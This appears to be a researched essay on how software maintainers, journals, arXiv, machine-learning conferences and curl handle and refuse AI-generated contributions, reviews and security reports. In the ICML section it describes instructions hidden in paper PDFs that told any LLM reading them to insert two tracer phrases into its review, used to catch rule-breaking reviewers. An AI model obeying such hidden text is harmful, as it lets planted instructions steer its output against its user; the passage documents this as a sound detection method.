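| 1% | 9 (10% of all refusals) | 5 (1% of all refusals) |
| 5% | 45 (36%) | 25 (6%) |
| 10% | 90 (53%) | 50 (11%) |

In the 5% row, when a tenth of submissions are AI-generated, the maintainers correctly refuse 80 pull requests and wrongly refuse 45, so more than a third of their refusals are wrong. Equally perceptive maintainers at a project where half the submissions are AI-generated would be wrong in only 6% of their refusals. If maintainers learn to trust their instincts while AI-generated submissions are common and those submissions then become rarer, a larger share of their accusations will therefore be false, even though they are as good at spotting AI-generated work as before.

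The harm from wrongly suspecting a contributor depends on what the maintainer does next. If the maintainer immediately closes the pull request or bans the contributor, an innocent person loses the patch and perhaps access to the project, whereas a question takes only the time needed to answer it.

### The reply, and how LLVM arrived at it

Under LLVM's policy, a maintainer who thinks the 400-line pull request (PR) breaks the rule should paste a fixed text and request changes. The text begins "This PR doesn't appear to comply with our policy on tool-generated content" and includes a link to the policy and a request for further justification of why the work is valuable enough to review.

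Reid Kleckner, an LLVM developer, drafted the policy in a public pull request, and *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kleckner, 2026) preserves its 17 patches. In August 2025, a reviewer of the first drafts pointed out that they gave maintainers no way to reject a low-quality pull request "without significant justification", and suggested a fixed reply that maintainers could copy and paste to point to the policy. Kleckner agreed, having heard the same from someone else, and added one that day.

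That first version treated the contribution's worth as the main issue. It described the pull request as *extractive*, a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* for a contribution that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project. Maintainers were to paste the reply, add an "extractive" label if it applied, and then stop responding. This version remained in the drafts until 13 January 2026, when Kleckner rewrote the procedure. Kleckner closed the policy's pull request three days later.

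| | Drafts from 25 August 2025 | Text adopted in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the reply begins | "This PR appears to be extractive" | "This PR doesn't appear to comply with our policy on tool-generated content" |
| When to add the label | With the reply, if applicable | Later, once the discussion is clearly off track |
| What to do after replying | "Refrain from further engagement" | No such instruction |
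| If the contributor doesn't improve the work | From October, ask moderators to lock the thread | Ask moderators to lock the thread |

The drafts drew several objections. One maintainer liked how easy the procedure was but worried that it required someone "to make what amounts to an accusation". Only some people would feel secure enough to do that, so the project would apply its rule inconsistently.

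The same maintainer gave an example of how disengaging could backfire. A company pays someone to add a feature to LLVM, and that person submits a poor AI-generated pull request. The reviewers are two maintainers and a coworker. One maintainer adds the label, and both maintainers withdraw to save time. The coworker, whose employer requires staff to use AI tools, sees nothing wrong and approves the change. The project's workflow now treats it as ready to merge.

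A contributor objected from the other side, calling the label a "shaming mechanism" for anything that failed to meet a reviewer's unstated standards. Others focused on the drafts' wording. The October version called sending unreviewed work "an attempt to extract work" from the community. hubert-reinterpretcast (2025), a reviewer on the same pull request, referred Kleckner to feedback that the wording should attribute less intent to senders. By December, the draft stated only that sending unreviewed output extracts work from maintainers, whatever the sender intended.

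The January patch is consistent with these objections, but Kleckner described it only as "Iterate on violation handling text", so it is unclear which of them prompted the change.

The adopted reply is more impersonal than the drafts because it opens with the policy. The drafts opened with a verdict on the contribution and only linked to the policy at the end. Both the drafts and the adopted reply use "our" and "us", so the maintainer writes on behalf of the project. The comment still appears under the maintainer's account, and "doesn't appear to comply" is that maintainer's opinion, so a colleague looking at the same pull request might not have pasted the reply.

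The reply also invites an argument about merit, because it asks for evidence of the patch's value, which a refusal based on a rule is supposed to make irrelevant. A person who did the work can answer, so the question protects people whom the maintainer wrongly suspected. But an agent can answer too, within seconds and at any length. The drafts told maintainers not to reply to such an answer. The adopted text doesn't forbid maintainers to stop replying, but it no longer tells them to, so those who stop can't cite the policy as the reason.

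### A test that nobody can measure

The maintainer must now decide whether the contributor's answer is good enough. According to the policy, a contributor can make a change less extractive by reducing its size or complexity, or by making it more useful to the community. But the policy describes these factors as "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the decision to the maintainers.

Kleckner was open about this throughout. In another LLVM thread, *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, he adopted a definition of slop as "unwanted" AI-generated content and explained that "unwanted" refers to maintainers' subjective judgements of a contribution's value.

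LLVM tried a more objective test. On 1 October 2025, Kleckner added advice that newcomers keep their first contributions below 150 new lines of code, not counting tests. When he presented the draft for comment, he said the number was "completely arbitrary" and based on a glance at recent changes. One developer replied that a newcomer from a company might reasonably submit much more after several rounds of internal review, and that reviewers wouldn't want to count lines. The December draft advised newcomers to start small but gave no number.

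A maintainer could have checked the 400-line pull request against the limit at a glance, but the limit would also have excluded good work and allowed a 100-line patch that nobody had read.

The Carpentries adapted LLVM's policy in May 2026 and kept this feature. Its version describes the factors that make a contribution extractive as subjective and leaves the decision to maintainers, but it encourages them to raise concerns in a chat channel or on a call with other maintainers. A maintainer who does this and then writes "we" may be reporting what several people think.

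### The label and the lock

If the discussion makes no progress, an LLVM maintainer should add the "extractive" label, whose stated purpose is to help other reviewers decide where to spend their time. Reviewers who trust that maintainer may then not look at the pull request at all, so one person's judgement can decide the outcome.

Moving the label to this later stage gives it a better basis. In the drafts, a maintainer could apply it after reading only a suspicious description. Now the maintainer normally has an exchange to go on, and another reviewer can read it to check whether the contributor answered the questions. The label is still public and unflattering. The Carpentries announces it with a second fixed reply, which says "We have assigned this contribution the 'Extractive' tag" and suggests a human review, a smaller change or a clearer focus.

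If the contributor fails to make the change "meaningfully less extractive", the maintainer should, as a last step, ask the moderators or administrators to lock the conversation, which stops outsiders from commenting. Kleckner had said he was thinking of someone who uploads slop, receives a warning and responds with more slop.

At this point the refusal is no longer one person's act, because a moderator who was not part of the argument decides whether to end it. The maintainer can truthfully tell the contributor that someone else is handling the matter. However, the moderator must rely heavily on the maintainer's assessment, since only someone who knows the code can tell whether a revised patch is worth reviewing. A contributor looking for someone to blame would still see the maintainer's name first, at the top of the thread.

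LLVM's procedure for violations never tells anyone to close the pull request. The Carpentries recommends locking and closing it together.

### Who closes pull requests in practice

LLVM's procedure is more elaborate than the usual response to a pull request that a maintainer regards as slop. In a sample of 1,786 pull requests, Raskin and colleagues found that 97.9% were closed without merging, half of those within about six and a half hours. Only 11 were merged, and the typical pull request had one comment.

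Maintainers did most of the work by hand. They alone flagged 97.5% of the pull requests as slop and closed 90.0% of those whose closer was visible. Bots closed 5.9%, and authors closed the remaining 4.1%. Two repositories supplied 42% of the sample: Transformers, a machine-learning library, and Click, a Python library for building command-line tools. Without them, bots closed 10.2%, but maintainers still closed 83.5%.

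Maintainers cited their project's AI policy in 141 cases, about 8% of the sample, and its general contribution guidelines in 88. Other common reasons were that the change made no sense (122) or had no value (92). Many of these projects may have had no AI policy to cite. Even so, maintainers seem to rarely base a refusal on a written rule in the cases where one would be most useful.

The most common response was no explanation. Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests received none, although they count 439 without one, about a quarter. They suggest that tired maintainers stop commenting after handling many such submissions, but allow that some projects may have a policy of not answering or may have discussed the pull requests in private.

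rqlite's policy openly permits closure without comment. Silence is quick, and it gives the contributor no sentence to quote or dispute. It also removes everything that could make the refusal impersonal. The contributor still sees the maintainer's name but no rule, and has to guess the reason. A maintainer who wants to save time without this drawback could paste a one-line link to the policy.

### Refusals with nobody's name on them

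Projects can also have software deliver the refusal, or set limits that stop a contributor from opening the pull request. The table compares these methods with the ones above.

| Method | Who makes the judgement | What the contributor sees |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's fixed reply | One maintainer | The maintainer's account, writing about "our policy" |
| Closure without comment | One maintainer | The maintainer's account and no reason |
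| Vitest's label and three-day limit | The maintainer who applies the label | A label, then an automatic closure |
| A bot that checks for required items | Whoever wrote the check | A bot's account and, usually, what is missing |
| A limit on open pull requests | Whoever set the limit | A restriction that applies to all outsiders |
| Ghostty's denouncement list | The maintainer who denounces the contributor | The contributor's own account on a public list |

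The "maybe" in Vitest's "maybe automated" label makes it less accusatory than "slop", and a wrongly suspected contributor can prevent the automatic closure by replying within the three days. An abandoned pull request closes without another human decision. But if an agent replies, a maintainer must again judge whether a person wrote the text.

Raskin and colleagues found 119 pull requests that a bot had flagged or closed. The bots did best with what software can check, such as whether the author had filled in the project's template or supplied proof of testing. When Transformers' bot flags an account, the common reasons it lists include that the account is new or has copied an unusually high number of repositories within 24 hours. These reasons are facts about the account rather than guesses about the code, but genuine newcomers also have new accounts.

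Other bots guess whether a pull request is AI-generated. Refined GitHub's bot has told contributors "This looks like an AI-generated PR", but coming from software doesn't make that guess any better founded. When Electron, a framework for desktop applications, closes a pull request automatically, it invites contributors who think the bot made an error to resubmit. Automatic refusals need an appeal route like this, because otherwise contributors will look for a maintainer to complain to.

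LLVM's policy forbids automated review tools from publishing comments that no human has reviewed, and an October draft also stated that AI should not make the final decision on a contribution. The project holds its reviewers to the same standard as its contributors. So an AI tool can help an LLVM maintainer write a refusal but can't deliver it in the maintainer's place.

GitHub has added settings that let projects avoid refusing pull requests one by one. In February 2026 it introduced controls over who can open pull requests, including an option to disable them. In June it let projects limit how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once. A maintainer who uses these settings makes one decision in advance about all outsiders, without assessing any particular patch or its author. The settings don't require anyone to detect AI, so using them can't lead to a false accusation.

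Hora and colleagues report that the Rust compiler team has instead moved to let individual reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright. Kleckner cited Rust's draft policy as an influence on LLVM's. A reviewer with this authority doesn't have to show that AI was involved, which removes the weakest step, but does have to defend the judgement that the work is burdensome.

### Ghostty's denouncement list

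Ghostty's rules make refusal more personal for the contributor. In *the driver not the car*, 1984commitlog quotes an early version, harsher than today's, under which bad AI users would be "banned and ridiculed in public". The curl project has made the same threat to people who send worthless security reports. In January 2026, Ghostty announced that it would immediately close unsolicited AI-generated pull requests and ban people who contributed bad AI-generated work.

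Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* now provides for a public denouncement list. Maintainers add people who produce bad contributions that are "clearly AI", and the list blocks their future contributions. Other projects may use it to identify what the policy calls bad actors. The rules apply only to outsiders, because the policy sees people as the problem, not the tools. Maintainers may use AI at their own discretion, and many do, because they have shown they can be trusted with it.

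Hashimoto wrote the software that manages the list and released it for any project to use. According to its documentation, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), a project keeps a text file of account names. A plain name means someone has vouched for the person, and a minus sign in front means someone has denounced them. A reason can follow the name, such as the documentation's example, "Submitted AI slop". A maintainer can denounce someone by posting a comment that begins with "denounce", and the software then updates the file. It can then close that person's pull requests automatically.

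After a maintainer denounces a contributor, later refusals require nothing more from the maintainer. The first refusal is very personal because it describes the contributor rather than the patch, names their account, and stays public after the code is forgotten. If the maintainer denounced them in a comment, the maintainer's name is public too. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, quotes Hashimoto's description of denouncing as a measure for "very bad users", but each project decides whom to denounce and for what.

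The list works best against people who care about their reputation. An operator who doesn't care can open a new account for the agent, although Ghostty also requires someone to vouch for newcomers, which would still stop it. In the version published in February 2026, the software's automatic check also skips accounts it recognizes as bots, so it would catch an agent only if the agent posted through an ordinary user account.

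Mistakes are more serious here than under LLVM's procedure, where a wrongly suspected contributor is asked for justification and can answer. A contributor whom a Ghostty maintainer wrongly denounces is blocked. Projects can also set the software to read each other's lists, in which case a second project will automatically turn the person away because of a decision by a maintainer who has never seen what they submitted there.

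## Journals, preprint servers and conferences

Most major publishers do not accept an AI system as an author, and journal editors can apply this rule by reading a paper's title page. Software maintainers who suspect AI usually have to guess how a stranger wrote the code.

### Why an AI cannot be an author

The rule is based on responsibility and applies whatever the quality of the work. COPE, whose forum discussed the appeal dispute described earlier, argues that authors must be able to take responsibility for their paper, declare conflicts of interest, and manage copyright and licence agreements. An AI tool can't do any of these, partly because it isn't a legal entity. Human authors may use AI, but COPE expects them to disclose it in the paper.

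ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals in January. That section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, tells authors not to list AI as an author and makes humans responsible for checking whatever AI helped to produce. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's adaptation of ICMJE's recommendations, explains that this is because an AI cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Elsevier and Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, also have explicit rules, according to the fact sheet *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*.

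An editor doesn't need to judge the research to refuse a paper because it lists a chatbot as an author. Even a model that writes a flawless proof can't sign a copyright agreement or answer to an investigation if someone alleges fraud.

Authors can satisfy the rule against listing an AI as an author by deleting its name and resubmitting the same paper. After that, only the disclosure requirement covers the AI's contribution, and many authors ignore it. HKUST Library cites a 2025 report that up to 22% of the computer science papers in one study showed signs of LLM use. In a manual check of 200 of those papers, only 1% disclosed it. The authorship rule therefore mostly affects people who are open about what they did. It completely excludes only AI agents that have no person willing to sign for them.

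An AI agent that a journal won't accept as an author may be able to publish elsewhere. Agents4Science, a conference first held at Stanford University in October 2025, required AI authorship. A journal editor can refuse an AI author without implying that nobody should publish the work.

### Proof that someone else has reviewed the paper

arXiv is a server for *preprints*, papers that researchers share before peer review. It holds nearly three million of them, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing. Volunteer experts called moderators check each paper before it appears. They don't review the research in detail, but they do decide whether a submission is a scholarly article at all. In *moderating principles* (2022), a moderator of the computational linguistics section described borrowing the US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's test for obscenity: you know it when you see it. This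 worked reasonably well, but marginal cases kept coming up, and the moderator began to write down the reasoning behind each decision to stay consistent.

Since October 2025, arXiv has replaced some of this judgement with tests that are easier to check. The first applied to computer science papers that survey existing research (review articles) or argue for an opinion (position papers). arXiv now considers these papers only if a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025).

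arXiv's stated reason was volume. As 404 Media reported, it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and LLMs had made papers without new research quick to write. arXiv complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". It also said that it was enforcing an old rule more strictly. It had never accepted many review articles, but moderators had made exceptions for papers of academic interest by researchers they knew of.

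Those exceptions depended on what a moderator thought of the paper and its author. Now the moderator looks for documentation of peer review, and a refused author can no longer get anywhere by arguing that the paper is good. The moderator also doesn't have to accuse anyone of using AI, because the rule covers every review article, whether or not AI wrote it. The moderator still has to judge whether a paper belongs to either category, since an author could add a small experiment to a survey and submit it as new research.

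The rule hurts careful human authors. Researchers post preprints so that they don't have to wait for peer review, and a position paper on a current controversy may be out of date by the time a journal accepts it. They can still post it elsewhere. Stanford Digital Repository responded to the change by inviting Stanford authors to deposit such papers there and receive a permanent identifier immediately.

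Acceptance at a conference meets arXiv's requirement for these papers, so part of the work of judging their quality passes to conference organizers. Some organizers were soon refusing AI-written position papers too.

In January 2026, arXiv also began requiring first-time submitters to find an endorser, an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a university or research institute had been enough. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions. Endorsement resembles Ghostty's vouching system, except that a researcher who declines to endorse a stranger does so in private, and no moderator has to refuse the paper.

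### A year's suspension for unchecked AI text

The principle behind the authorship rule also supports penalties. arXiv holds people who sign a paper fully responsible for its content, however it was produced. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced penalties for authors who sign text they have not checked.

arXiv bans authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output, according to a post by Dietterich quoted in 404 Media. His examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note to fill in a table with the real numbers. The ban lasts one year, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will. The Next Web reports that a moderator can't impose the ban until a section chair confirms the evidence.

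A leftover remark from a chatbot is about as close to proof as a reviewer gets. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers rarely have anything like it. arXiv's test misses authors who proofread, but an author who reads closely enough to remove every trace has done at least part of what the rule requires. Dietterich concluded from this narrow evidence that "we can't trust anything in the paper". A moderator who accepts this can stop at the first invented reference without assessing the argument.

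By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing a more flexible penalty. He told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year's suspension, and that arXiv then requires peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on why they were suspended. This requirement typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

arXiv normally holds all of a paper's co-authors responsible, except those whose names were added without their permission. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv won't suspend everyone. It expects the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper, and may also suspend that person.

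arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. Sigurðsson said the difficulty was less a shortage of tools than the work of testing and installing them, since they soon become outdated as models change and users adapt. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

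### Two papers a month

arXiv's next rule doesn't require anyone to detect AI. Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit at most two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could produce, and moderators would restrict submitters who were well above it. AI has made that limit hard to identify. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out what authors should be allowed to do and improves its moderation tools.

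Until then, each moderator had discretion over these limits (Gault, 2026). A moderator who used that discretion was telling a particular researcher that they were submitting too much. With the cap, moderators no longer need to have that conversation, and software can count submissions.

The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators spend time on those too, and that a joint paper counts only against the co-author who uploads it. A group of five could therefore still submit ten papers a month by taking turns. Dietterich blames a relatively small proportion of authors for a large number of low-quality papers. The limit will restrain them if they work alone, but it will also delay some prolific researchers whose papers are good.

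These rules haven't stopped the growth in submissions. arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when the first three rules were in force. Growth might have been faster without them, and the monthly totals can't show the effect of any one rule. Sigurðsson said in July that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for checks had risen faster.

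The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Boboris does not break this figure down, so it can't be read as a count of complaints, but it suggests how much correspondence they would have to handle under a refusal procedure.

Authors can appeal when arXiv declines a paper, and a written rule may help them in an appeal more than it helps the moderator. Section chairs seldom overrule a moderator's judgement of a paper's content, but they will review procedural questions. An author can prove that a journal accepted a survey, but has much less evidence to offer against a moderator's finding that a paper is unoriginal.

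### AI-written papers at ICLR and NeurIPS

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once. *Program chairs* run the selection, *area chairs* each oversee a batch of papers, and reviewers often have their own papers under review. In the 2026 review cycles, the three main conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) enforced rules on AI use. ICLR and NeurIPS refused papers because of how the authors had written them, and ICML because of how the authors had reviewed other people's work.

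| Conference | What broke the rule | How the organizers found it | Papers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Invented references in a paper | Software searched for each reference, then at least three people checked | An unstated share of 779 |
| NeurIPS, position papers only | AI wrote too much of the paper | Commercial detection software | 178, and 123 more at risk |
| ICML | A reviewer who had agreed not to use AI used it | Hidden instructions in the papers, then a human check | 497 |

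ICLR allowed authors to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, it announced it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use, but only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. Detection software could flag papers for them to examine, but a flag alone was not enough to reject a paper.

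Most of the enforcement against papers concerned their references. According to ICLR's retrospective, software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several databases and on the web. It often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English, so area chairs checked every flagged reference and the program chairs checked them again. ICLR rejected all papers with references confirmed to be invented and opened an appeal channel for mistakes.

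ICLR desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, about 4%, including papers refused for other violations. It attributes the unusually high rate partly to invented references. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis using AI detectors in which 9% of the papers were more than half AI-written. That would be roughly 1,750 papers, over twice as many as ICLR desk-rejected for all reasons. Some of those authors may have disclosed their AI use, which ICLR permitted.

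NeurIPS (2026) was stricter with position papers, requiring people to write them substantially themselves and limiting AI to copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs called this a conservative approach and said they took it because AI-written papers create an acute risk for peer review. They then had Pangram, which makes AI detection software, check the submissions. In June, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 18.4% of them and ask for evidence of substantial human engagement with another 12.7%. The chairs said they had first run several analyses to verify the software and rule out significant numbers of false positives.

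ICLR and NeurIPS needed different evidence because their rules differed. ICLR held authors responsible for errors, and anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists. NeurIPS banned AI writing, and carefully checked AI text may contain no errors, so the chairs had to rely on a detector. That makes the refusal harder for authors to examine. Authors whom ICLR wrongly refuses can send a link to the supposedly nonexistent paper, but authors whom NeurIPS wrongly suspects have to show that they did their own writing, which may depend on whether they kept drafts.

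### AI-written reviews at ICML and ICLR

ICML's stated reason for its refusals was the least personal of the three, because the organizers had no objection to the papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A forbade LLMs entirely, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, and everyone under Policy A had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs.

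To catch violations, the organizers added text to every submission's PDF that was invisible to human readers but instructed LLMs to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, which allows more than 14 billion combinations, so a person was very unlikely to write both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000. A person also inspected each flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

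ICML's method misses many reviewers who used LLMs. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could remove it or edit the phrases out afterwards. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Even so, ICML caught 506 reviewers, who had used LLMs in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

Of these, 398 were *reciprocal reviewers*, people designated to review other papers in return for having a submission of their own reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows this "regardless of the merit of the submission", and ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned reviewers that their own papers could be rejected. Agarwal and colleagues added that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

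The chairs therefore needed only the rule, the reviewer's agreement to it and the two phrases, and didn't have to judge the paper, the review or the reviewer's motives. But the penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong and whose paper might have been excellent. If they look for someone to blame, the colleague who broke the agreement is a more obvious choice than the chairs.

Agarwal and colleagues describe no appeal procedure. In an update eight days later, they thanked people who had written to admit a violation and accept responsibility. This is some evidence that people can accept a severe refusal when the rule is clear and the proof is strong, but those who wrote are hardly a representative sample.

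ICLR left decisions about AI-written reviews largely to its area chairs. It ran two detectors on all its more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one possible sign of a poor review. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who had used an LLM for the wording if their judgements were sound, but it planned to drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality.

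The analysis that Plagiarism Today reported classified 21% of ICLR's reviews as fully AI-generated, while ICML caught 1%. These figures can't be used to compare the reviewers' honesty, because ICML counted only violations by people who had promised to avoid LLMs, and its method caught mainly those who pasted in a model's answer unchanged.

### When reviewers lose their anonymity

Referees at these conferences normally work anonymously, but in November 2025 a bug in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviewing, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone collected and circulated the names for more than 10,000 papers. A commenter, possibly the same person, publicly identified the reviewers of 600 papers. ICLR found that outsiders were harassing and intimidating reviewers and offering them bribes. It also reported in its retrospective that reviewers felt pressured to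 change their scores.

This pressure was meant to influence scores, which the reviewers could still change. ICLR stopped them from changing scores, froze the discussion, restored the reviews and scores from before it began, and gave each paper to a new area chair so that attackers would no longer know whom to influence. It also banned offenders from its own community and rejected their papers. But many of the cases involved people outside that community, and those with no papers at ICLR had less to lose.

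Nothing in ICLR's accounts connects the harassment to its AI rules. The incident suggests that hiding a reviewer's name can prevent pressure that a rule might not.

arXiv's moderators have less protection than anonymous referees. arXiv may acknowledge them publicly, but it tells authors not to contact them about a submission and to write to its support staff instead. Officials such as Dietterich, Wijers and Sigurðsson explain the rules under their own names, while the moderator who applied a rule to a particular paper stays in the background. An angry author can easily find Dietterich, who may never have seen the paper.

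Program chairs sign more refusals than anyone else in this comparison, but they share the responsibility. Seven officials signed ICML's post about its 497 rejections, and each refused author can see that ICML applied the same test to hundreds of others. A journal editor who signs a rejection letter shares the blame with fewer people. A maintainer who closes a pull request alone has no committee to share the blame and often no private channel for the argument.

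The ICML post and ICLR's accounts of the leak and its aftermath mention no complaint or attack by an AI agent. ICLR attributes the harassment to people. If an agent did attack an editor, the authorship rule would at least give the editor a human author to contact, and perhaps an employer, as in COPE's case. But the names on a title page aren't always reliable. Sigurðsson says that some unaffiliated arXiv submitters have listed a research collaboration as an author without telling it.

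## Bug bounties and security reports

If a journal wrongly rejects a paper, the author can send it to another journal. But if a software project wrongly rejects a report of a security flaw, the flaw stays in the program, and an attacker may find it too. A project that refuses AI-written code loses some good code, but refusing AI-written security reports could let attackers break into its users' computers through a flaw that somebody had already reported.

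### Why a project can't ignore a report

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thinks the world has perhaps 30 billion installations of it, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He has also published figures and reasons for each change in how the project handles security reports.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg (2024) explained that security reports always come before other bugs, so a worthless report takes time from fixes and new features and improves nothing. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), he wrote that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. Each report therefore takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, and if one in 20 describes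 a real vulnerability, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirms.

People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore any report that involved it. He answers in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how someone found it. No law requires the project to fix its flaws, but its reputation depends on doing so, and some of its developers sell support contracts that include secure releases.

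People outside the project can also overrule a refusal. A confirmed vulnerability normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams use to decide what to update. curl assigns its own numbers, but a reporter who thinks curl wrongly withheld one can appeal to MITRE, which settles such disputes. Stenberg says the project considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because someone else would then issue numbers for the real ones.

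Paying for reports gives people a reason to send weak ones and to argue about them. From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty through HackerOne. According to the Linux news site LWN, it offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

### From a question about AI to the end of payments

In May 2025, Stenberg announced two new rules, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Anyone who reported a curl flaw through HackerOne had to say whether they had used AI to find it or to write the report. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood what they had reported. The team would also instantly ban anyone whose report it considered AI slop. Stenberg added that the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help.

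Neither rule barred a report because AI was used to produce it. A person could admit to using AI and still have the report considered, and the ban depended on the team's opinion of the report. By Stenberg's count, curl would have lost nothing at that point by banning all AI-assisted reports.

The bans did little. By July, about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg called banning new users "toothless" because they could open another account the following week, and HackerOne's reputation penalties had the same weakness. He considered charging a fee that good reporters would get back, but thought it hostile for an open project and awkward to run. He also considered ending the rewards, but doubted that this alone would stop the AI submissions, since many senders seemed to believe they were helping.

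Good AI-assisted reports then began to arrive. In September, Stenberg publicly praised Joshua Rogers, who had sent a long list of bugs found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyzer. The list had led to 22 fixes by then, according to aggregoctt's *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. Stenberg described Rogers as "a clever person using a powerful tool" and blamed the worst reports on people who asked a chatbot and barely understood the answer. By January 2026 he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

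Despite these reports, curl stopped paying bounties on 31 January, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. One week that month had begun with seven reports in 16 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, told his mailing list that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. Rogers thought ending the bounty was a great idea, according to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

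When Stenberg announced the decision, he did not blame AI alone. He said that reports that were not obvious slop had also become worse, and that some reporters argued at great length that a finding was important but never helped fix it. HackerOne's figures showed curl's volume rising sharply over the previous year, while other open-source programs, such as those for Ruby and Node, stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected the money was a big part of the explanation, but those other programs paid rewards too, so money alone can't explain why curl had more trouble than they did.

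### What happened after the payments stopped

When curl ended the rewards, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports became less frequent, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* could not tell whether the end of the rewards or the move to GitHub was responsible. Some slop had already arrived through GitHub.

Stenberg concluded in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move to GitHub was a mistake. Among other problems, the team could not publish rejected reports or label the slop there. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and the reports that came in were different.

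| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| 2025 as a whole | More than double the rate of earlier years | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One scan by Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

The figures for spring 2026 come from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), which also reports that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good.

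In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg said that reports had improved mainly because of better tools, and he does not credit the end of the rewards. He said HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the improvement. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Ending the rewards also did not keep the volume down for long. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The volume might have been higher if curl had kept paying, but nobody can check that.

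The good reports wore the team out more than the slop had, because each one needed a fix as well as an answer. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife told him she was worried about his hours. So curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called this the "summer of bliss". When asked what would happen in an emergency, he said the team would read about it in August.

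The July closure was curl's most impersonal refusal. It depended on the date, so nobody had to judge a report, guess its origin or doubt a reporter's honesty. Like any refusal of security reports, it risked delaying fixes, and a flaw found on 2 July could stay open a month longer than necessary.

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that the company's OSS Scanner had found. A rule against AI-found vulnerabilities would have excluded this report. A malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it, although the attack needed so many conditions that a crash was more likely. curl confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought its next release forward by two weeks. In May, Stenberg had written that curl's last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023.

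By October, all of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. In May 2025, curl would have lost nothing by banning AI-assisted reports, but by October a ban would have excluded all of these.

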